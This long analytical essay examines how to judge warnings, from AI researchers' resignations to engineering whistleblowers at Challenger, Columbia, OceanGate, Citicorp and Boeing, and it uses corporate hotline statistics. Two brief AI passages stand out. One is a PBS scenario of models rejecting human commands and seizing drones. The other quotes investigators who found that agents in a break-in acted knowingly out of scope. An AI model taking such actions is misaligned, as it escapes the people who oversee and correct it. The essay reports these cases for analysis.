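Once a warning starts to spread, people may believe it because it is popular. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger as likely when they can easily recall examples, and repetition makes examples easier to recall. Each person who repeats the warning makes it seem more plausible to the next, who may then repeat it too. Some people who privately doubt it also go along to avoid disapproval.

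A cascade can start even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and each reader forms a private impression of it that is right two times out of three. Readers decide one after another whether to share it, after seeing what earlier readers did. They share it if it seems more likely to be sound than worthless, and follow their own impression when the evidence is balanced.

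If the first two readers share a warning, the odds that it is sound rise from even to 4 to 1, because each favourable impression doubles them. If the third reader privately thinks the warning is nonsense, the odds halve to 2 to 1, which still favours the warning, so the third reader shares it anyway. Every later reader does the same, whatever they privately think. Even after a million shares, the only evidence is the first two readers' impressions, and there is still a one in five chance that the warning is worthless. By the same arithmetic, one sound warning in five goes unshared because its early readers happened to be unimpressed.

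Real readers don't act in such an orderly sequence, and many share things they have not judged at all, which makes the count of shares even less informative. As Lichtenberg stresses, a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's reach is not evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton. The four departures support this fairly well. Hinton and Coxon both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the danger did not grow a hundredfold between February and September 2026 because a hundred times as many people saw a post about it.

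A warning's reach affects what powerful people do. Within about 48 hours, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October while members weighed a package of AI bills. Politicians have good reason to respond to a frightened public, but they would be mistaken to treat a large audience as evidence of expert support.

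### Why did some people dismiss Coxon?

Some critics dismissed Coxon because he was new to Anthropic. Reports of his time there ranged from six weeks to four months, the figure he gave Axios. Hospital staff in Hornsey's experiment also discounted a colleague who had been at the hospital for three weeks. But Coxon's short stay at Anthropic is weak evidence of how well he knew the industry, because he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, one of its main models.

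Lambert writes that others made a scapegoat of Coxon "based on account metadata, personal factors, etc." Social media account details can help expose an impostor, but here they were nearly worthless because Coxon's colleagues had already confirmed under their own names that he had worked with them.

Coxon was not a safety researcher and had no special skill in testing whether a model is dangerous. But people who apply for safety jobs usually worry about AI already, so concern from a researcher whose job was to make models more capable seems slightly better evidence than the same concern from a safety researcher. *TIME* made a similar point when it described his departure as a sign that concern had spread beyond the safety teams, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

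Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, attacks this inference in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was worried long before he trained a large model. He reports that Coxon held a fellowship at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds effective altruist causes. For the scholarship, Goertzel relies on a third party's reading of the foundation's filings. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

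If Goertzel is right, Coxon's years in the laboratories are weaker evidence about the danger, since he might have reached the same conclusion without them. They are still just as good evidence of his colleagues' views. Goertzel also has a stake in the dispute, because Coxon wants to halt the kind of work Goertzel has spent his career on.

Goertzel also thinks Coxon's movement planned the publicity, and some evidence supports this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about AI were recruiting online content creators to spread their message, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast on the day Coxon posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups for help in advance, which he calls normal practice. He sees opportunism rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved knew how widely the post would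 spread. Planning is also a poor explanation for the difference in reach, since the same groups had been trying to get attention for years.

The most serious complaint was that Coxon gave no specifics. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he named no dangerous project, produced no emails and described no occasion when managers had ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for *Puck*, said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

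They were right about the missing evidence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so. That is a much milder claim than "Neither company is acting responsibly". His thread also did not explain how AI might kill everyone. Ramkumar, the reporter, supplied a scenario on PBS in which models learn to train themselves, reject human commands and take control of drones or robots.

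Forlini slightly overstated her point when she said that the researcher proposed nothing to the public. In the thread, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. She also sensibly suggested that a vague warning may make it easier for other employees to speak up, since they would not feel they had to prove a case.

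### Can someone defend the man and reject the forecast?

Lambert wrote that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions" and noted that established researchers had vouched for him. He said a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, shared Coxon's views. But he called the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

Coxon's fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. Lambert accepts that AI already helps researchers a great deal, but he argues that current models remain weak in intuition and creativity, and that people still have to decide how to divide up computers and staff. He expects these limits to reduce the gains, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

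Lambert also gives two reasons for discounting insiders in general. They work among people of almost religious intensity, which he thinks distorts their sense of technical progress. He also argues that many of them are too sure about what comes next because they bet on AI early and were right again and again. He makes the second argument carefully, admitting that their forecasts have been better than his own. Their good record on how fast models improve is still some reason to listen to them about self-improvement, which is a question of the same kind.

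Lambert rejected the forecast, but he still worries about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and thinks companies are not watching their models closely enough. One reader replied that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. The reader quoted investigators who found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope, but that their ethical hesitation "very rarely limited their behavior". Lambert and his reader disagree about the next few years of AI without relying on claims about Coxon's character.

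### How did reporters decide whom to believe?

Many reporters who spread the warnings doubted they could judge them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Its journalists published them anyway because members of Congress needed to know what AI's creators believed, and because it seemed reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

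The first reason is sound, since it is news that these people are afraid, whether or not they should be. The second doesn't fit Coxon well. He told *TIME* that he left because progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. Outsiders could see much of the evidence for both concerns. Access to secret models would matter far more if he had said that one of them could do something the public had not seen.

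In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Casey Newton (2026) called AI companies flawed messengers because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking favourable rules. He could understand why most people had dismissed the danger as fantasy. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers can allow for possible bias.

A month later, Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* described the difficulty more bluntly. A friend had sent its author a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, which had published Dreyfus's attack on AI in 1965. The author found the report's advice sensible, but its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few like-minded writers whose values and reasoning he distrusted. He concluded that he did not know who the reliable narrators were. In *The Irish Times*, the columnist Linehan (2026)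 asked *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* and complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers.

A RAND report that relies on the same few writers adds little evidence for their claims, just as followers who repeat a guru's views add little in Goldman's example. But the author's dislike of those writers doesn't show that their arguments fail. His preferred policy, in which public institutions decide what is safe to build, also doesn't depend on trusting the writers.

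### Which parts of the four warnings can anyone check?

Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power was the easiest to check, because OpenAI's records could settle it. The company had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Within days of his departure, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share.

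Hinton once thought that human-level AI was decades away. His revised timeline has held up well, because progress since 2023 has been much faster than his earlier view would suggest. But no measurement of progress can confirm his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. Sharma named no decision, product or event that an outsider could investigate.

Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe has mostly held up. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it publicly, at some risk to their standing with their employer. But "the people building AI" is a broad group, and Coxon's own thread said that many at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming because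 it covers only the next ten years, while the survey set no deadline. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

Events in 2026 gave good support to two more of Coxon's claims. Progress did not slow, and METR estimated in November that AI itself accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That counts against Lambert's expectation of modest returns, although a speedup of less than double is far from a runaway process. The summer's break-ins showed that companies can lose track of their models. Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's own account, notes that the company was sometimes unaware of the hacks for weeks. But Coxon already knew about the break-ins when he wrote and they were grounds for his warning, so they don't test it.

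None of this shows that extinction is likely, and waiting will not settle the matter quickly. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives zero. The first thinks survival is 90% likely and the second thinks it is certain. If everyone is still alive in ten years, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, which is only weak evidence against the first person's estimate.

Warnings with short deadlines are easier to prove wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. It did not happen in that time, and the engineer's name does not appear in Lichtenberg's comparison. Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon was talking about major risks in late 2027 or 2028, which is soon enough for reporters to go back and check.

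## What happened to engineers whose warnings were later tested?

An engineer's warning that a particular machine will fail in particular conditions can be proved right or wrong much sooner than a warning that AI may end civilisation. Roger Boisjoly's best-known warning was tested in less than a day.

Boisjoly was a 47-year-old senior scientist at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, according to Air Mail. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. After a launch in January 1985 that followed exceptionally cold weather, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, which they call blow-by, and left black soot in front of the second. Boisjoly suspected that the cold had stiffened the rings and made them seal too slowly.

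Roger Boisjoly had complained forcefully inside Thiokol for months. He warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company could lose a flight "along with all the launch pad facilities".

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the estimated temperature of the O-rings in the January 1985 launch. People on the call later gave evidence to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone asked Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch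 at 75°F.

Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat". Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The commission found that a booster joint had failed.

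Flight reviews normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. That night, Boisjoly and Lund recalled, they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. The two boosters had six of these sealed joints, three on each.

### Did the engineers present their data badly?

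Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the Challenger engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* he complained that none of the 13 charts they sent to NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and that the charts left out 92% of the launch temperatures. He drew the missing graph himself, giving the coldest flight a damage score of 11 and the 75°F flight a score of 4. He thought nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

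Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied to Tufte in a paper written with Boisjoly. The engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights with blow-by. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data in September 1985 but received nothing. Tufte's graph also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which could differ by 11 degrees. It scored all kinds of damage together, although the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.

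The reply clears the engineers of ignoring data they had. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he had also told the commission in 1986 about other data he had sought for months without success. The paper presents the evidence as mixed. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then pulled the plates slightly apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, the seals had held in four ground test firings with rings at 47°F to 50°F. The paper concedes that two cases of blow-by were not a strong argument by themselves.

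Tufte was still right that the flights without damage mattered. The commission counted seven earlier flights with O-ring damage, and someone who looked only at those would see little connection with temperature. But the 17 flights without damage were all at 66°F or above. Across all 24 flights, damage occurred on all four at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. No one can know whether the graph would have changed NASA's mind.

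### How does a known fault become acceptable?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why so many competent people had been willing to fly the Challenger shuttle with joints they knew were faulty. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book, which appeared on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group sees something that should not happen under its own design, investigates it, and decides that the risk is acceptable. After the next flight succeeds, the group compares new damage with what it has already accepted instead of with the original design.

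The shuttle's O-rings were not meant to erode at all. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and engineers blamed a defect in the putty that protected the joint. After that, erosion up to this depth counted as "within the experience base", as Robison and colleagues show. Erosion reached 0.068 inches on a flight in April 1985, but NASA kept flying the shuttle. That summer NASA formally made the problem a reason to stop launches, but the manager of its booster project then waived the restriction six times in a row. The officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* did not know about the waivers.

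By then Boisjoly seemed to be the one departing from normal practice. His own charts included Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly, and he had accepted those reasons for ordinary weather. His colleagues had discussed the soot several times and launched anyway, so he was asking them to be alarmed by something familiar. A newcomer who had never seen the earlier reviews might have found the soot more shocking but would have had less standing to say so.

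Vaughan thought most of those involved were following their organisation's rules, and she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives. Boisjoly felt managers were under great pressure to launch. Both could be right, since a manager under pressure will more easily accept a risk that colleagues have already accepted.

NASA's reasoning was weak because it treated earlier safe flights as a test of the joints. If every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. Twenty-four safe flights were therefore poor evidence that the joints were safe, especially since none had taken place in such cold weather.

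### What did Rodney Rocha ask for?

Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, helped lead the team that assessed the damage. He wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. He emailed a manager to ask whether the engineers could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

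The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that managers had turned down or cancelled three separate requests for images, partly because nobody had presented a formal requirement. Rocha drafted an angry email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's own safety posters. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

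Investigators later fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing, at more than 500 miles an hour. It knocked a hole about 16 inches across, which settled an argument about whether something so light could do serious harm. Before the accident, engineers had relied on a computer model calibrated with pieces hundreds of times smaller.

Foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs, and the shuttles had always returned, so managers saw foam loss as a maintenance problem. The Columbia accident board noted that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Its chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger used Vaughan's ideas, but she had worked with the board, so the chapter doesn't independently support them.

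In an email he never sent, Rocha worried about damage to the heat-resistant tiles, especially near the landing gear, but the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's edge. He was still right to ask for pictures, because checking would have taken little effort and seven lives were at risk. His request would have been reasonable even if serious damage had been very unlikely.

### Why did OceanGate fire David Lochridge?

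Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, removed people who objected to a risk rather than gradually coming to accept it. OceanGate was building a carbon-fibre submersible, later named *Titan*, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, became the company's director of marine operations in 2016.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how Lochridge inspected the *Titan* before his department took it over. On 18 January 2018 he sent managers a list of 26 components that needed attention. The next day he argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting, which Rush recorded. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes Rush as telling him that checking the design was "not everybody's job". This was boundary work, because it treated the hull as a matter for engineers and Lochridge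 as an outsider. OceanGate fired him four days after the meeting.

Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, and OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation. It emailed the Coast Guard, which never received the message. Lochridge withdrew his complaint that December, worn out by the legal fight.

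More than 20 submersible specialists also signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices. The letter was respectful and avoided personal attacks. The society whose conference had prompted the letter did not formally send it, but Rush received a copy and telephoned the organiser. He did not change his plans, despite the letter's tone and the signers' experience.

For more than a year, the results seemed to support Rush. The hull survived an unmanned dive to 4,000 metres in June 2018, and that December he took it to 3,939 metres alone. OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. In April 2019 a passenger who owned a submarine heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush of a possible flaw in the hull. Six weeks later a pilot found a crack in it. OceanGate did not tell its customers or the authorities, and blamed its support ship for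 the cancelled expedition.

Rush then had a new hull built, which imploded on 18 June 2023, killing him and four others. Lochridge had left three years before the new hull existed, so his list of 26 faults did not predict the accident, but his demand for proper testing applied to both hulls. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also criticised the company's engineering process.

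OceanGate continued to judge critics by their character. In 2022 a contractor raised safety concerns, including a loud bang that passengers had heard inside the submersible. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. Like Google's firing of its chip-design whistleblower, these dismissals show how a company treated its critics, but not whether the critics were right.

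### How much danger was the Citicorp tower in?

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, which stands on tall columns under the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, a student's question led him to check how it would behave in diagonal winds. The student may have been Diane Hartley, but LeMessurier could not remember the student's name. Hartley was writing a Princeton thesis on the tower and had asked his firm about diagonal winds, and a member of staff had assured her that the building was safe.

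The city's building code required engineers to check only for winds blowing straight at a building's face. LeMessurier calculated that diagonal winds raised the force in some braces by 40%. The builders had also bolted the joints he had expected them to weld, and diagonal winds raised the force on the bolts by 160%.

The two percentages differ because the building's weight presses the joints together, and the bolts carry only the remaining pull. Suppose the wind pulls on a joint with a force of 100 and the weight presses on it with a force of 75. The bolts then carry 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 140, they carry 65, which is 160% more.

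William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring it down had a one in 16 chance of striking in any year. Reporting this was against his own interest because it could have ended his career. Citicorp's managers believed him, and for several weeks welders worked at night to cover more than 200 joints with steel plates. The public heard the full story only in 1995, when *The New Yorker* published it.

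Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later reanalysed the tower with modern methods. They found that diagonal winds were not the special threat LeMessurier had feared, and recommended re-examining whether the repairs had been necessary. Even if he overestimated the danger, he was right to act on the calculations he had, and the student's question still deserved a proper answer because the firm had not checked.

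Nobody can now test the warning directly because the repairs changed the tower's structure. Acting on a warning often removes the evidence that would have shown whether it was correct.

### What have regulators found about Boeing's 787?

Sam Salehpour, a longtime Boeing engineer, took his concerns about the 787 to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in January 2024 and went public that April. According to Rose (2024), in *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*, he said that Boeing's shortcuts in joining sections of the fuselage could greatly shorten the plane's life and eventually cause it to break apart in flight. He also said the company had retaliated against him.

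His claim has two parts, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that Boeing left gaps wider than its specifications allowed. Boeing had found such gaps by 2021 and stopped deliveries for long periods while it dealt with them. AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Completes 787 Fuselage Gap Inspections* reports that the company later checked more than 100 stored aircraft. Boeing's head of commercial aeroplanes said the faults were the width of a human hair and did not affect safety.

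The second part of the warning is that the gaps are dangerous. Boeing said it had found no fatigue in the composite panels of planes up to 12 years old, Fortune (2024) reported. The Chronicle describes a Boeing test in which engineers swung 300-pound weights into a section of fuselage and then applied loads 15% above normal 40,000 times, and the damage did not spread. An early test aircraft with the same gaps went through 165,000 simulated flights, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims*.

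Boeing's tests are much better evidence than NASA had for its O-rings, because Boeing deliberately tested beyond normal use, while NASA relied mostly on flights that had returned safely. But Boeing did the testing itself, and a test aircraft cannot show whether workers assembled every later plane equally well.

The FAA has not published its findings on Salehpour's claims. According to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*, his lawyer said in a June 2025 letter that the agency had finished its report and substantiated many of his concerns. Even if the lawyer's description is accurate, those concerns may be about procedures rather than the risk of a plane breaking up. The letter came out on the day an Air India 787 crashed, killing more than 260 people. India's preliminary report found that both engines had lost their fuel supply just after take-off, so the crash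 does not support his claim about the fuselage.

In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of some 787s after Boeing found that production records were missing. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, says the concern is that lightning could ignite a fuel tank. This is a different fault from the one Salehpour reported. It seems closer to one that another employee reported in 2024, which involved checks where the wings meet the body. Boeing promised to "celebrate" that employee, Rogelberg (2024) reported. The 2026 order therefore doesn't confirm Salehpour's warning, but it seems to support his colleague's.

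### Which engineering warnings proved wrong?

Edward Yourdon had written standard textbooks on software design when he and his daughter Jennifer published *Time Bomb 2000*. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. The Yourdons advised readers on how to prepare for failures lasting from a few days to ten years.

Some systems did fail on 1 January 2000, including one that processed images from American spy satellites, but electricity, banking and telephones kept working almost everywhere. People usually defend such warnings by saying they prompted the repairs. That defence is fair to Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant who raised the alarm in 1993 and was saying by 1999 that the worst would not happen. It doesn't work for Yourdon, who knew about the repairs and expected them to fall far short. Countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy,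 also escaped serious trouble.

Yourdon was right about the fault and how it worked, but wrong about how many failures would happen at once and how quickly people could fix them. His software expertise was much less relevant to the last two questions.

Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, also warned NASA that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch *Challenger*. Its engineers knew the vehicle, could see the ice and had a clear idea of how falling pieces might damage the shuttle. *Challenger* was lost, but not because of the ice. If the O-rings had held, people might now remember the launch as one that went ahead safely despite two warnings.

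But a safe landing doesn't always show that an alarm was false. In December 1988 the crew of the shuttle *Atlantis* used a camera to look at its tiles, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the damage was bad enough to kill them. Engineers on the ground, working from poor pictures, told him it was nothing serious. *Atlantis* landed safely with more than 700 damaged tiles. Gibson had judged the damage more accurately than the engineers, although they were right about the outcome.

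### Why can't famous cases give a likelihood ratio?

People often study engineers whom disasters proved right to learn how to recognize a trustworthy critic. These engineers often had direct access to data, described specifically how something would fail, and named the conditions under which it would happen.

| Warning | Access to data | How it would fail | Stated condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
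| Boisjoly, *Challenger* | Yes, but with most temperatures missing | Cold rings seal too slowly | Launch below 53°F | A joint failed and seven people died |
| Rocha, *Columbia* | Partial, so he asked for images | Heat gets in through damaged tiles | Severe damage in a critical place | Foam had broken a different part of the wing, and seven people died |
| Lochridge, OceanGate | Yes for the vessel, little for the hull design | An untested hull gives way | Dives with people aboard before proper tests | The first hull cracked, and a later one imploded, killing five |
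| LeMessurier, Citicorp | Yes | Bolted joints pull apart | A strong diagonal wind | Repairs came first, and later analysis found less danger |
| Salehpour, Boeing 787 | Yes | Gaps cause fatigue in the fuselage | Long service | Boeing confirmed gaps, but nobody has shown the danger |
| Rockwell, *Challenger* | Yes | Ice strikes the shuttle | Ice on the launch pad | Ice did not cause the accident |
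| Yourdon, year 2000 | Yes for software, little for most individual systems | Programs misread the date | 1 January 2000 | Failures were few and mostly minor |

Critics who were wrong, or whose warnings remain unproven, showed all three features about as clearly as those who were right. Rocha and Lochridge, who were proved right, had less complete data than Rockwell, and LeMessurier's forecast was much more precise than Lochridge's.

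Seven hand-picked cases can't show that the features are worthless either, because a feature's likelihood ratio also depends on how often it appears in mistaken warnings. That rate is unknown because the cases are selected on outcome. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and investigators search the files for anyone who predicted them, but they seldom examine warnings about things that worked.

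Suppose inquiries find that 90% of vindicated engineers had described a specific failure. If 90% of mistaken engineers had done so too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and describing a specific failure doesn't help distinguish the two groups. If 45% had, the ratio is 2, and if 9% had, it is 10. The inquiries' findings about vindicated engineers would be the same in all three cases.

The number of mistaken or untested warnings is also unknown and could be very large. The *Columbia* board found that NASA was flying the shuttle under waivers for more than 3,000 items whose failure could destroy it. Two faults destroyed a shuttle in 113 flights. An engineer who had objected strongly to a randomly chosen waiver would probably never have seen the part fail. The objection might still have been sensible, but no inquiry would have brought it to public attention.

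Hindsight also makes the vindicated engineers look more credible than they did at the time. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly couldn't quantify the risk, and an earlier flight at 75°F didn't fit his best evidence. Investigators already knew which joint had failed when they read his memos, so they could ignore the other concerns engineers had raised about the shuttle.

The *Challenger* commission saw how strongly O-ring damage was linked to cold only after it added the 17 undamaged flights to the seven damaged ones. To study warnings the same way, a researcher would have to collect every written objection to, say, a hundred launches or buildings, including objections that nobody remembers because nothing went wrong. Some regulators and employers record the outcome of every report they receive, whether or not an accident follows.

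## Which kinds of reports turn out to be true?

The largest records of this kind come from company hotlines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to set up internal systems for staff to report wrongdoing. The companies investigate the reports and record the results. The substantiation rate is the share of closed reports that investigators find wholly or partly true. Because the records include reports that were not substantiated, they avoid the selection bias in collections of cases where engineers were proved right.

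In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from NAVEX, the world's largest provider of hotline systems. Most of the reports had little to do with technology or fraud. Human resources issues, such as discrimination and harassment, accounted for 54.9% of them, and accounting for only 0.7%.

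### Is a secondhand report worth less?

Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand whistleblowing report than a firsthand one, according to Stubben and Welch's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They studied over 2 million hotline reports made to more than 1,000 public companies between 2004 and 2017. By contrast, in 2019 President Trump dismissed a complaint about one of his telephone calls because the whistleblower had only "second hand information". An official form for intelligence staff had also once required reliable firsthand information before an inspector general could find an urgent concern credible.

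Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) explains that a secondhand reporter either heard about the misconduct from someone else or came across evidence of it without seeing it happen. An employee who finds a suspicious invoice in a shared folder would count as secondhand. Among reports whose files showed how the reporter knew, 44.3% came from people directly involved, 20.6% from witnesses and just under 15% from secondhand sources, Welch wrote in CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

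Welch asked experienced compliance officers to explain the finding, which did not surprise them. They said that people sometimes file petty or self-serving complaints about their own treatment but rarely do so for somebody else. For example, an employee might report a colleague for moving his stapler, but his coworkers probably wouldn't report it for him. Secondhand reporters also tend to check a story before passing it on.

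The compliance officers also thought that many people with firsthand knowledge never report it, some because they took part in the wrongdoing and others because they fear retaliation. Both groups have more reason to keep quiet when the matter is serious, so some of the best firsthand complaints would never be made.

Firsthand reports were also more often about human resources, while secondhand reports were more often about accounting and business integrity. In NAVEX's figures for 2025, the typical organisation substantiated 39% of its reports about workplace conduct and 50% of those about accounting. At those rates, secondhand reports would be only 28% more likely to be substantiated even if they were all about accounting and firsthand reports were all about conduct. More specific differences in subject could explain more, because victims presumably file most retaliation complaints themselves,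 and investigators seldom uphold those.

An abstract of Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives a larger figure, "nearly twice as likely". A 47.7% increase makes substantiation about one and a half times as likely, and Welch rounded it to "almost 50%". Both figures could be right if "twice" refers to the odds. For example, if managers substantiated 35% of firsthand reports and 51.7% of secondhand ones, the chance of substantiation would be 47.7% higher for secondhand reports, while the odds would almost exactly double, from 0.54 to 1.07. Otherwise the abstract exaggerates, and one and a half times is the safer figure.

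### Who decides that a report is true?

A substantiated report is one that the company's own investigators agreed with. Stubben and Welch could not check those verdicts because NAVEX did not let them see what the reporters had written. In their 2019 paper, they concluded only that "management views many secondhand reports as credible" (quoted in Whistleblower Network News, *Study*, 2019).

Later experiments by Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), reported in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, showed why this caution was sensible. Managers trusted secondhand reports more than firsthand ones because they assumed that an employee reporting firsthand might be acting out of self-interest, but believed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. According to the Harvard Business Review abstract, managers say they trust firsthand reports more.

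The managers' belief could produce the whole result. Suppose 60% of both kinds of report are true and investigators never uphold a false one. If they distrust firsthand reporters and uphold only half of their true reports, the firsthand substantiation rate is 30%. If they investigate secondhand reports more thoroughly and uphold 74% of the true ones, the rate is 44%. The secondhand rate is again nearly 48% higher, although both kinds of report are true equally often.

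The reporter's sex may also affect the verdict. *Reject or Protect?*, a study of how people respond to reports of workplace abuse, argues that when an allegation has little corroboration, third parties are less likely to act on it if it comes from a woman. Women's reports could then be substantiated less often even if they were no less accurate.

Lawsuits and fines offer a partial check on whether reports are true, because courts and regulators don't rely on a company's own judgment. Welch reported that companies with more secondhand reports from employees faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them the following year. Companies with more secondhand reports from outsiders received fewer and smaller government fines. He did not find the same link for firsthand reports. This fits the idea that secondhand reports alert managers to real problems in time to fix them, but companies that receive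 more of them may also be better run in other ways.

The compliance officers' point about petty complaints is convincing, so part of the gap between the two kinds of report is probably real. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

### How much does a name add?

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations it received. The table gives median substantiation rates for different kinds of report.

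| Kind of report | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|
| Reporter gave a name | 50% |
| Reporter stayed anonymous | 34% |
| Made in person, by email or by other direct means | 60% |
| Made through a website | 39% |
| Made by telephone hotline | 33% |
| From an employee | 43% |
| From a third party, such as a customer or supplier | 33% |

These figures are enough to estimate a rough likelihood ratio, which compares how often a signal appears in correct reports with how often it appears in incorrect ones. At the median organisation, 55% of reports are anonymous, so 1,000 closed reports would include 550 anonymous and 450 named ones. Investigators substantiate 34% of the anonymous reports and half of the named ones.

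| | Substantiated | Not substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Named | 225 | 225 |
| Anonymous | 187 | 363 |
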